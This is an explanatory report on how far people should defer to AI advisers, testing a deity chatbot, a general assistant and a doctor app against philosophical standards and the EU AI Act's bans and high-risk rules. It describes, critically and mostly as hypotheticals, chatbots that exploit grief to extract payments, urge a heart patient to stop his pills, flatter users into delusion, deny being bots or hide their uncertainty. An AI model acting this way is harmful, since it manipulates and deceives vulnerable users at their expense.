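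None of this requires believers to avoid AI. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer in Israel, does not object to a tool trained on Jewish texts that helps people understand Jewish law, provided they know it is artificial. Brother Govindananda, a monk of the Self-Realization Fellowship, sees AI as the next step after books for sharing his late guru's teachings. His organisation is moving slowly because it wants safeguards against invented answers. But he believes a chatbot could never give a disciple what a guru can, even a guru who has died.

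A secular assessor shouldn't decide whose theology is right, but she can ask people from the tradition whose name a product uses what authority in that tradition requires, and compare their answers with the maker's claims. One sympathetic cleric isn't enough, because people within a tradition disagree. A church can also authorise a chatbot to explain its teaching, as the Redeemed Christian Church of God did with Apostle Stephen. That authorisation gives members some reason to accept the chatbot's account of church doctrine, but not the same reason to follow its advice on mental health.

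### What believers say in defence of chatbots

Believers have reasons for using chatbots that critics can be too quick to dismiss. Vikas Sahu, the founder of GitaGPT, told Bharath that many people in distress have nobody to talk to, and that many gurus want money and are hard to speak to openly. The family in Chennai who turned to ChatGPT after a death have since found a compassionate guru, but he has limited time. Bucar, who is sceptical of these products, says abuse scandals have helped make chatbots look less biased and less likely to do harm than clergy. Peter Hershock of the East-West Center told Columbia News Service that the popularity of the AI monk Yang Mun reflects a real need for confidential, non-judgemental advice.

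Marcos Cruz, a 17-year-old Catholic who helps lead a parish youth group, writes in *Should you heed AI’s spiritual advice?* (2026) that a chatbot is never irritable and is there when you can't sleep and wonder whether God exists. But he worries that his generation is "mistaking the doorway for the room". In a survey published with his essay, only a quarter of *U.S. Catholic* readers agreed that using AI for spiritual questions had made them more likely to read the Bible or other spiritual books. The readers chose to respond, so they may not represent Catholics in general.

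These are good reasons to talk to a chatbot, especially for the family in Chennai, who had found their first guru cruel, but they are weaker reasons to believe what it claims. A kind chatbot can comfort the family and still be wrong about what happens after death.

Vy Le, a mindfulness instructor in San Diego, told Bharath that she felt her dead father's presence while using AI, and that AI helps people find their "inner guru". No experiment can show that a spirit never speaks through software, but an assessor can ask the deity chatbot the same question many times in fresh conversations. If it tells the widow that her husband wants her to sell the house in 60 out of 100 conversations and keep it in the other 40, at least 40 of those messages are wrong about his wishes, which should concern believers as well as sceptics.

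### Verdicts on the three test systems

The verdicts below assume that each maker has published no evidence beyond the product itself.

| Standard | Deity chatbot | General assistant | Doctor app |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable than the user (Raz and Zagzebski) | Not shown, and impossible to check for claims about the dead | Not shown for moral advice | Plausible, but not shown |
| Evidence a lay person can use (Goldman) | Fails | Weak | Weak until the maker publishes its errors |
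| Reliable signs of the truth (Hauswald) | Fails | Unknown for moral advice | Could pass after testing |
| Understanding (Hills) | Fails when the god gives commands | Passes if users weigh its reasons | Matters little for diagnosis |
| Less risk of doing wrong (Enoch) | Fails | Not shown | Could pass, for example for a parent with a sick child |
| The user's own values (Giubilini and Savulescu) | Fails if the god's wishes replace hers | Passes only if it asks about them | Passes if patients make the trade-offs |
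| Standing in a tradition | Fails unless the tradition recognises it | Claims none | Claims none |

Deference to the doctor app is the most likely to be justified. If independent tests showed that its current version was more accurate than users' own judgement and rarely missed emergencies, people could reasonably defer to it on the symptoms covered by those tests. They should still see a doctor if they have relevant information that the app lacks. They should also make their own decisions about trade-offs, such as whether a treatment's side effects are worth a few extra months of life.

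Deference to the general assistant is reasonable on well-tested factual points, such as what an employer's expenses policy requires. But without a record of good moral advice, the assistant is more useful as a source of arguments and questions about whether to report the colleague, and a user who follows its bare recommendation defers too much.

The deity chatbot fails almost every standard. A widow can reasonably use it to find a verse or put her grief into words if she knows it is a chatbot. If her tradition recognised it as a guide to scripture, she would also have some reason to accept its account of what the scripture teaches. But that recognition wouldn't give it any information about her husband's wishes, so she has no good reason to sell the house because of what it says.

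## Deciding whether the EU AI Act prohibits the system

A chatbot can attract far more deference than is warranted without breaking the law. The EU AI Act bans only a short list of uses, called prohibited practices. Two of them could cover a system that invites undue deference. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Authorities began to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

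An assessor will rely heavily on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain each ban with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the bans mean. But the Commission has to follow its own guidelines unless it can justify a departure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because breaches carry the act's highest fines, so a doubtful case is probably not prohibited.

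### The tests in Article 5(1)(a)

A system breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all four of these tests:

- Somebody places it on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- It deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
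- That decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition. Suppose an app uses a deceptive avatar, and a user comes to harm after she stops taking her medicine because the app made a factual error that would have misled her just as much in plain text. The app deceived her, but the avatar didn't cause the harm.

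Neither ban covers a system that causes severe harm without changing anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that neither covered systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything harmful. The EU had to add a separate ban, which the Commission says applies from 2 December 2026.

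The market test is easy to meet because it covers free and paid apps, including those offered in the EU by companies based elsewhere. A widow who uses the app privately has no duties under the act, but a church that puts a chatbot on its website is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The church can therefore be responsible along with the company that built the chatbot.

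### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, such as showing an image too briefly for a person to notice. Chatbots that only exchange text will rarely use them, so most cases will depend on whether the system uses manipulative or deceptive techniques.

The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. These techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. For example, a chatbot might detect that a widow agrees to more when she misses her husband late at night, and request money only at those times.

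No human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission says that a system can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from human feedback if people reward manipulative replies. This is a realistic worry, since Claude's users were more likely to approve of potentially harmful conversations. However, the Commission exempts incidental manipulation, provided the maker has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely.

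A maker could challenge this reading because the article contains the word "purposefully", and a habit that nobody chose doesn't seem purposeful. The article covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, but those words describe the distortion and don't settle what makes a technique purposeful. A court could therefore read the article more narrowly than the Commission does.

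Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. A model's ordinary mistakes, such as invented facts, may fall outside the ban if its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. The general assistant's maker could use this defence more easily than the doctor app's maker.

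### Does a god's voice deceive someone who knows it is software?

A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" supports the maker's case that the system is allowed, but doesn't guarantee it. The European Commission says that visible labels reduce the risk of deception, but a labelled chatbot could still fall under the ban in some cases. The act's preamble also covers techniques that deceive people even when they are aware of them.

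There is a good case that using a god's voice is not deceptive in itself. A user who has read that AI writes Krishna's replies is rather like someone watching an actor play him on stage. She understands the convention, and nobody has told her anything false. Authorities must also respect freedom of religion, so they should be reluctant to rule on whether a god could speak through software.

But the notice corrects only a mistake about what produces the words. A widow can know that software produces them and still believe that a god guides them, or that the app has learned something about her husband.

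An authority would do better to examine particular claims than the voice. If a maker says that every answer comes from scripture when a general model makes them up, the authority can show that this is false without relying on theology. It can also ask what information the app has to support a message such as "your husband is suffering". If the app has none, the maker has no basis for presenting the message as news of him. The clearest deception is a character that denies being a bot, as some in the Text With Jesus app reportedly did.

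The title "doctor" is easier to judge, because it suggests qualifications anyone can check. A user who knows that the app is software may still assume that a regulator has approved it or that a physician reviews its answers. If the title and white coat give her that impression and neither is true, they mislead her about something that matters to her decision. An assessor can find out whether users make these assumptions by asking a few hundred of them what they think "AI doctor" means.

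A persona is therefore best treated as deceptive only when it leads people to believe something false that is relevant to their decisions. Even then, the Act prohibits the system only if it also meets the tests for distorted behaviour and harm.

### When persuasion becomes distortion

A technique materially distorts behaviour only if it substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's own behaviour.

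The Commission borrows from consumer law, under which a practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision. For the AI Act, authorities should consider the system's effect on an average member of the group it targets. For the deity chatbot, that means a bereaved worshipper, who may be much easier to influence than the average adult. If a system tailors its messages to each user, an authority can also examine its effect on a particular user.

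The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotion as well as reason as long as it is open about the system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. Manipulation is usually covert, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. Consent can also make a difference. For example, the Commission would allow a language course that uses subliminal techniques if learners knew about them and freely agreed.

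A scripture app could lawfully show a user a verse that praises generosity, name a charity and state that the app's maker takes 5% of each gift. It would move towards manipulation if it hid the commission and told the user that the god had noticed how little she gave.

Deference alone doesn't prove distortion, since patients who take a competent doctor's word can still make an informed decision. If users treat a plain chatbot as an oracle of their own accord, they may be deferring too much, but the maker hasn't necessarily used a prohibited technique.

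### How much harm is significant

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it lasts, and whether it can be undone. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually won't meet the Act's threshold for harm, but serious injury and encouragement to suicide will.

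The guidelines set no minimum sum for financial harm. Small payments can add up, so an assessor should total them. A pensioner who gives a chatbot €20 a week for two years has lost €2,080, which may matter more to her than the same loss would to someone richer. In its 2026 report, the European Commission said it would watch how national authorities interpret significant financial harm.

The ban can apply before anyone has been harmed. In one of the European Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack, the ban applies even though the maker wanted to improve their health. A maker isn't responsible for harm from outside causes that it couldn't reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression after a private crisis. But a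 company that markets an app to bereaved people would struggle to argue that their grief was unforeseeable.

### Exploiting age, disability or social situation

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, materially distorts that person's behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The system doesn't have to use a deceptive technique. An authority also doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the provision is based on the assumption that these groups are already less able to protect themselves. The *Prohibited practices* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) under Article 5(1)(b), apparently by mistake, so it wrongly lists a manipulative or deceptive technique as a requirement.

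The age ground protects children and older people, and the disability ground covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities, which could breach the ban by exploiting their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products, or by steering them into harmful behaviour. Another therapeutic chatbot in the guidelines uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Neither ban applies to it because the temporary discomfort isn't significant harm and there is no hidden aim beyond healthier habits.

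artificialintelligenceact.eu argues that a chatbot that exploited young people's vulnerability in a similar way would probably fall under the ban too. It adds that this could apply to general chatbots as well as those sold for therapy, since the article depends on a system's objective or effect and doesn't mention its intended purpose.

The European Commission doesn't count loneliness or "grievances" as a "specific" situation, because anyone may experience them. Its guidelines don't mention grief in this passage, but the same reasoning seems to exclude it. The argument that widowhood qualifies because it is a legal status also looks weak. The Commission accepts some legal statuses, but its examples are conditions such as extreme poverty, heavy debt and insecure migration status, and many widows are in no such position.

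Bereaved people can still qualify on other grounds, such as dementia, deep debt caused by a spouse's death, or grief that has become a long-term mental illness.

The act does not list faith as a ground of vulnerability either, but its preamble gives religious minorities as an example of a vulnerable group. The same app might therefore exploit a protected vulnerability among Hindus in Portugal but not among Catholics there. The vulnerability would have to come from belonging to the minority, for example if a family relies on a Krishna chatbot because no temple or priest is nearby.

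Article 5(1)(a) may still apply when a system exploits only grief or loneliness, because manipulative techniques often rely on such weaknesses. If both bans seem to fit, the Commission would choose by the dominant feature of the case, applying Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets one of the protected groups and Article 5(1)(a) if the technique would work on anyone.

### The deity chatbot, comforting and steering

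Suppose the deity chatbot costs €10 a month. Its comforting version quotes scripture in the god's voice and tells a widow that her husband is at peace. She sleeps better and still sees her friends.

The steering version waits a few weeks and then tells her that he can't rest until she pays €6,000 for rituals. It also tells a widower with heart disease that taking his pills shows a lack of faith.

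| Test | Comforting version | Steering version |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful | Yes, baseless claims that exploit grief |
| Materially distorted behaviour | Little sign of it | Likely, if users would otherwise have kept their money or taken their pills |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Likely |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Probably lawful | Probably prohibited |
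| Article 5(1)(b) | Probably lawful | Prohibited only if it exploits a protected vulnerability |

The comforting version resembles a companion app that the European Commission considers harmless, which seems human and keeps its users engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The conclusion could change if the widow started spending every night with the chatbot and stopped seeing her friends, because the Commission also describes a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide.

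An authority shouldn't treat every religious payment as a loss. As the steering version's maker might argue, priests also ask for money, and many believers think a ritual is worth paying for. But the widow paid because of the app's baseless report that her husband was suffering. The widower's case is simpler because missing his heart medicine endangers his life whatever anyone thinks of the religion.

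The maker might also say that nobody programmed these demands. On the Commission's reading, that is no defence if the model learned to make them because they increased revenue. The maker would have a better defence if the chatbot had produced a single stray demand in a million conversations, and the maker had tested for such messages and blocked those it found.

Whether Article 5(1)(b) applies depends on who the users are. A healthy 45-year-old widow with a good job falls outside it, so an authority would have to prove the case under Article 5(1)(a). If the app targets 85-year-old widows with dementia, the authority can use Article 5(1)(b) and doesn't have to prove that speaking as a god is deceptive.

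### The general assistant and the doctor app

The general assistant will rarely breach either ban. Its maker claims no authority for it, and poor moral advice about a colleague's expenses isn't a manipulative technique. But the act doesn't exempt general-purpose chatbots, and the European Commission expects their makers to include proportionate safeguards against manipulation. The most likely breach would be persistent flattery that drew a user deeper into a delusion, as the American lawsuits against OpenAI allege. An enforcement authority would have to decide whether the flattery was a learned technique or an incidental fault, and whether the maker had done enough to prevent it.

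Mistakes by the doctor app don't amount to deception if its maker is open about them and corrects them. The title could mislead users, but in the invented experiment described earlier it added far less to over-reliance than confident wording did. A regulator who objected only to the title would struggle to prove material distortion. The case would be much stronger if the maker knew that the app's answers were often uncertain and had trained it to conceal this. If neither ban applies, the app may still be a high-risk system, subject to separate, strict requirements.

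### What evidence would prove distortion

The evidence has to show that the technique changed the decision by impairing people's understanding. A high weight on advice doesn't establish this on its own.

An experiment could test both by asking 600 volunteers who worship the god to imagine that they have lost a husband or wife. A chatbot then asks them to pay €500 for a ritual. For half of the volunteers, the chatbot speaks as the god and claims that the dead person is suffering. For the other half, it speaks as a plain assistant, describes the ritual and says it has no information about the dead.

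In this invented example, 24% of the first group agree to pay, compared with 9% of the second. 60% of the first group believe the chatbot has some knowledge of the dead person, compared with 15% of the second. The 15-point difference in payments is far too large to be due to chance, and the difference in beliefs suggests that people misunderstood what they were paying for. To separate the effect of the voice from that of the false claim, the assessor would need another group that got the god's voice without the claim.

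Imaginary payments are weaker evidence than real ones, so the assessor should also look in logs and complaints for users who paid, and compare what those users believed with what the maker knew.

The European Commission asks for sufficient indication, not certainty, that a technique is likely to distort behaviour, based on scientific knowledge and the technique's known real-world effects. The consumer-law test it borrows doesn't require proof that a practice affected a certain percentage of people. So an authority could act without an experiment, and a small average effect wouldn't automatically rule out prohibiting a system that seriously harms a few users.

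Makers should run such experiments with volunteers before launch. The act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not trials in real-world conditions. So a maker who wants to test on paying customers, with one version named after a god and another given a plain name, has to be sure that neither version is prohibited.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, including start-ups, the European Union's *Article 99* (2024) sets the limit at whichever is lower. If the deity chatbot's maker is a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €140,000. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

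A small company may have more to fear from losing its product. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

Which regulator supervises a system depends partly on who built the underlying model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the general-purpose model inside them, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would supervise the general assistant if the assistant's maker trained its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems, so they would handle a deity chatbot that runs on another company's model. Anyone who believes a system breaks the rules, including a relative of the user, can complain to an authority.

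As of early December 2026, no authority or court appears to have published a decision applying Article 5(1)(a) or (b) to a chatbot. In its May 2026 report, the European Commission said there was still no practical experience with the bans. One member state had asked about self-help chatbots that offer emotional support without counting as medical devices. The Commission replied that the most harmful of them might already fall under the two bans. It promised to monitor these chatbots and AI companions closely, but did not mention chatbots that speak as gods.

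## Deciding whether the system is or should be high-risk

A system that Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still be high-risk. Its maker can sell it in the EU only after assessing its risks, documenting how it works, keeping logs, providing for human oversight and reaching an appropriate level of accuracy. A system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval under EU product-safety law, or its intended purpose can match one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications.

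The fullest explanation of both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Like the guidelines on prohibited practices, they are not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, no final version seems to have been published, so an assessor who relies on the draft should recheck the result later.

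### What Annex III covers

Annex III lists specific uses under eight areas, and a system has to match one of those uses to be high-risk under the annex. Belonging to an area isn't enough, and the European Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive. The last column below gives invented cases that would probably qualify if the provider intended the system for that use.

| Area | Listed uses | Nearest case involving an AI adviser |
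|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, categorising them, recognising emotions | A god that infers grief from a user's voice |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for roads, digital infrastructure and utilities | None |
| Education | Admissions, marking, placement, detecting cheating | A seminary that marks exams with a scripture chatbot |
| Employment | Recruiting and managing workers | An employer that asks an assistant which workers to discipline |
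| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls and triage | A hospital that ranks emergency patients with a doctor app |
| Law enforcement | Assessing victims, suspects and evidence, polygraphs, profiling | Police who ask an assistant whether a statement is reliable |
| Migration | Polygraphs, risk checks, applications, identification | Officials who use a chatbot to test an asylum seeker's conversion |
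| Justice and democracy | Assisting courts and dispute resolution, influencing votes | A god that tells worshippers how to vote |

None of these uses is advice to a private individual about faith or morals. Freshfields, a law firm, finds that the draft's examples mostly concern AI that influences decisions about people's opportunities, services or rights. An official who uses a chatbot to judge an asylum seeker's faith is making such a decision, but Annex III has no entry for people who use a chatbot to make decisions about their own lives, such as a widow who asks one whether to sell her house.

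The entry on emotions is the most likely to apply to the deity chatbot by accident. It covers systems that infer feelings from biometric data such as a voice or heart rate. One of the Commission's examples is a smartwatch that tells its wearer how she feels, which counts even if nobody else sees the result. The deity chatbot would probably be high-risk for the same reason if it inferred grief from the widow's voice. It would not be high-risk under this entry if it only read her typed messages, even though it might learn just as much about her feelings from them.

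Having a priest approve every reply would not change the classification. The Commission says that human involvement can't alter a system's intended purpose.

### How intended purpose decides the doctor app's fate

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider means it to have, as shown by its instructions, marketing and documentation. Authority claimed in these materials can therefore affect the classification, but authority granted only by users usually can't. For example, an ordinary chatbot's intended purpose doesn't change if thousands of users decide it is a prophet.

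The doctor app could be regulated under the Medical Device Regulation, which covers software, including consumer apps, intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. An app presented as a doctor and used to assess whether chest pain can wait almost certainly has a medical purpose.

To be high-risk under the AI Act, the doctor app must also need a third-party assessment, which depends on the device rules. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Devices in class IIa or above must involve an independent "notified body", so the doctor app would be high-risk. Most class I devices don't need one and stay outside the high-risk category.

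Calling the app a wellbeing product may change whether it counts as a medical device, because the preamble to the Medical Device Regulation excludes software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing. If the maker drops the title and white coat, renames the app "Body Companion" and offers only sleep tips and stretching routines, it is no longer a medical device. But if its adverts still show a man asking about chest pain, the new name should make little difference, since the adverts count as evidence of its purpose. An app is harder to classify if its maker has removed every medical claim but it still answers medical questions. The test depends mainly on what the maker says, so such an app might not count as a medical device even though its users face the same danger.

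An honest maker can also struggle to tell a medical device from a wellbeing app. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, software for managing depression is a medical device, but it may consist of mood questionnaires, exercises and videos, much like a wellbeing app. The deity chatbot could also become a medical device, depending on what its maker promises. Comforting someone after a death is not a medical purpose, but treating prolonged grief disorder probably is.

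The law therefore gives the maker a strong incentive to change the app's title. But in the invented experiment on the doctor app, the title contributed far less to over-reliance than confident wording did, so changing it could remove most of the app's legal duties while leaving most of the over-reliance in place.

Annex III closes part of this gap, because it covers emergency triage systems that are not medical devices. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that assesses how urgently people contacting an emergency mental health service need help. An app that advises someone at home doesn't rank patients for an emergency service, so it probably falls outside this entry. That would change if a health service made the app the first point of contact for its emergency line.

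### Why a general assistant might be high-risk anyway

Moral advice doesn't make the general assistant high-risk, but other uses might. According to the European Commission, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, intends those uses too. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the product's overall presentation promotes them. For example, an assistant whose adverts show it ranking job applicants would be high-risk even if its provider disclaimed that use.

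The draft distinguishes intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, but then gives foreseeability as a reason to treat a use as intended. A provider could challenge this by arguing that it merges two concepts the act keeps separate. If the final version keeps the passage, providers of many general chatbots will have to either accept the high-risk duties or clearly exclude the listed uses in all their materials. A provider that excluded them could still offer moral advice as before.

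### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as the doctor app.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

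Systems on the market before the new dates will face the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after those dates. A doctor app that launches in July 2028 and never changes could avoid the duties indefinitely. That is unlikely, since makers regularly replace the model inside a chatbot, and a new model should surely count as a significant change.

The doctor app's duties may also be reduced before they take effect. Annex I lists the product-safety laws in two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B. During the negotiations, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that moving medical devices to Section B would leave them "high-risk" in name, without meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers,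 reports that Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into the device rules, but the Council insisted on keeping both sets. Medical devices stayed in Section A, and only machinery moved.

The dispute continues, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that Parliament hopes to vote on its position on that proposal in early 2027.

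The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a maker who sells a symptom-checking doctor app in the EU without the certificate it needs is breaking the law, whatever happens to the AI Act.

### What applies to systems that are not high-risk

Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission published guidelines on it (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers must consider users who may be vulnerable because of age or disability. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the guidelines say that a statement at the start of each conversation is one way to comply, but that it may not be enough for people who are distressed or likely to become attached. Such users may need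 repeated reminders.

The deity chatbot should therefore tell the widow that it is AI when she first opens the app and again during her long conversations at night. But Article 50 doesn't require it to disclose that it has no information about her husband. It could say "I am an AI" and then tell her that he is suffering, without breaching the disclosure duty.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce risks that may include harm to public mental health. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, they should consider whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. They must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's mental or physical health in which the model was directly or indirectly involved.

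These duties suit the general assistant better than the deity chatbot. If the assistant's maker trained its own model, one company controls both the model and the product. The deity chatbot's maker may only have written a prompt for another company's model. That company must consider manipulation in general, but may know little about this chatbot. If the prompt told the chatbot to ask for money, the harm would come mainly from the app, whose maker has no systemic-risk duties.

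### Could the Commission add moral or spiritual advice?

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III without passing a new law, on two conditions. The system must be intended for one of the eight listed areas, and its risk must be at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

Faith and morals fall outside the eight areas, so the Commission can't add them by this route. It might try to fit bereavement counselling into the area that covers essential private services. But that area's existing entries concern decisions about who receives a benefit, a loan, insurance or emergency help, and a court might well decide that a chatbot consoling the bereaved is too different. Medical advice to people at home would fit better, since the area already includes emergency healthcare.

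Adding a new area to Annex III would require ordinary legislation. Article 112 creates an opportunity to propose this, because the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether Article 50 needs to cover more systems.

Article 7's criteria for comparing risks bind only the Commission, but lawmakers considering a new area could use them too. They include how widely people use a system, what harm it has already done, whether that harm is reversible and whether other laws offer a remedy. Two of the criteria are directly relevant to deference.

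The dependence criterion concerns how far people depend on a system's outcome, particularly because they can't reasonably opt out. Someone who applies for a state benefit can't opt out of the software that assesses her claim, but a widow using an app can close it. Some of Claude's users asked it for permission to sleep, which suggests a dependence that makes closing the app difficult. Still, treating emotional attachment as equivalent to having no alternative would stretch the criterion.

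The criterion on imbalance of power covers people who are in a weak position in relation to the deployer because of differences in status, authority, knowledge or circumstances. This supports listing, and the case is stronger when a church runs the chatbot, because it has real authority over its members, who may fear its disapproval. A start-up that sells a deity chatbot has no such authority of its own and relies on the authority users give the god. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that meets the criterion.

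### The case for a new category

The best argument for a new high-risk category is that the act requires almost nothing of a deity chatbot beyond disclosing that it is AI, unless the chatbot engages in a prohibited practice. High-risk duties would require its maker to test it before launch and keep records that an investigator could read after a complaint. These duties would matter most for bereaved people, because grief alone doesn't bring them under the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups.

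Supporters can also point out that about a third of the practising Christians in Barna's survey had recently asked AI about faith or the Bible. But many of them probably used general chatbots, which a category for spiritual apps wouldn't cover.

Users may also grant authority to a general chatbot, treating its advice as binding even when its maker discourages this. A rule about false claims by makers can't protect these users. A duty to test for undue deference could protect them, but only if it applied to general chatbots too.

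A listing in Annex III would also achieve less than its supporters might expect. The Digital Omnibus notes that, among the uses listed there, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Makers of the other systems assess their own products, so unless lawmakers made an exception, the deity chatbot's maker would decide whether the chatbot was safe enough to sell.

### The case against

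Religious freedom is the most serious objection to listing spiritual advice as high-risk. High-risk systems have to be appropriately accurate, and no public authority should decide whether a chatbot's account of karma or purgatory is accurate. A large church could afford the paperwork for a chatbot that explains its own teaching, but a small religious community might not be able to.

The objection is much weaker against duties unrelated to doctrine. Fire regulations apply to temples without anyone judging what the priests say. A regulator could likewise require tests for whether a system demands money or advises users to stop taking medicine, and check accuracy only on verifiable points, such as whether a quoted verse exists.

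Defining "spiritual" is harder. A broad definition would cover horoscopes, meditation timers and perhaps a chatbot that plays a Stoic philosopher, while a narrow one would encourage makers to relabel their products. Sahu already calls GitaGPT a "companion", and many apps could quickly replace "spiritual" with "wellness", just as a doctor app can relabel itself.

General assistants could also avoid the high-risk label. The family in Chennai asked ChatGPT about karma, though it isn't marketed as a spiritual authority. If classification depended on intended purpose, the new category might cover dozens of small religious apps but miss the chatbots that most people use. The draft's approach to broadly marketed systems might cover general assistants after all. Their makers would then have a reason to write "not for spiritual or moral guidance" in all their materials, and users would probably still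 ask for such guidance.

The existing duties also fit poorly, because lawmakers wrote them mainly for decisions about people. An employer who uses AI to choose between applicants can assign a trained employee to oversee it, and must tell the applicants about it. When a widow prays with a chatbot at home, there is no employer to assign someone. She could oversee the chatbot herself, but that is no safeguard if she believes a god is speaking. The maker's staff could do it instead, but they would have to read her prayers, which is a serious intrusion. The duty to tell people about decisions concerning them would not apply, because the chatbot makes no decision about her.

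### What three possible categories would require

No EU institution appears to have proposed a category for AI advisers, so the three versions here are illustrations. The first covers systems intended for spiritual guidance. The second covers any system intended to advise private individuals on serious decisions about health, money, family or legal matters. The third and narrowest covers such advice only when the system is presented as a god, a member of the clergy or a qualified professional.

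| Category | Deity chatbot | General assistant | Doctor app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritual guidance | Covered | Covered unless its maker consistently excludes this use | Not covered |
| Serious personal decisions | Covered when it advises on the house or the pills | Covered unless its maker consistently excludes this use | Covered, even as a wellbeing product that gives health advice |
| Serious decisions plus a claim to authority | Covered until its maker drops the persona or blocks those subjects | Not covered | Covered while it calls itself a doctor |

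A category for spiritual guidance would require the deity chatbot's maker to test every kind of religious conversation, including harmless ones. A simple scripture search tool might avoid this through Article 6(3), which exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk and perform only limited tasks, such as preparatory work. The deity chatbot is very unlikely to qualify because it does much more than preparatory work. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, which an app may do if it assesses each user's grief to tailor its messages.

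A category for serious personal decisions would put the heaviest burden on the general assistant. Its maker would have to check, for example, whether rewording the question about the colleague's expenses reverses the advice, and keep enough logs to investigate complaints. This is the only version that directly addresses granted authority. But it would also cover almost every general chatbot, along with budgeting apps and divorce guides, which is hard to reconcile with lawmakers' intent to keep the high-risk category small.

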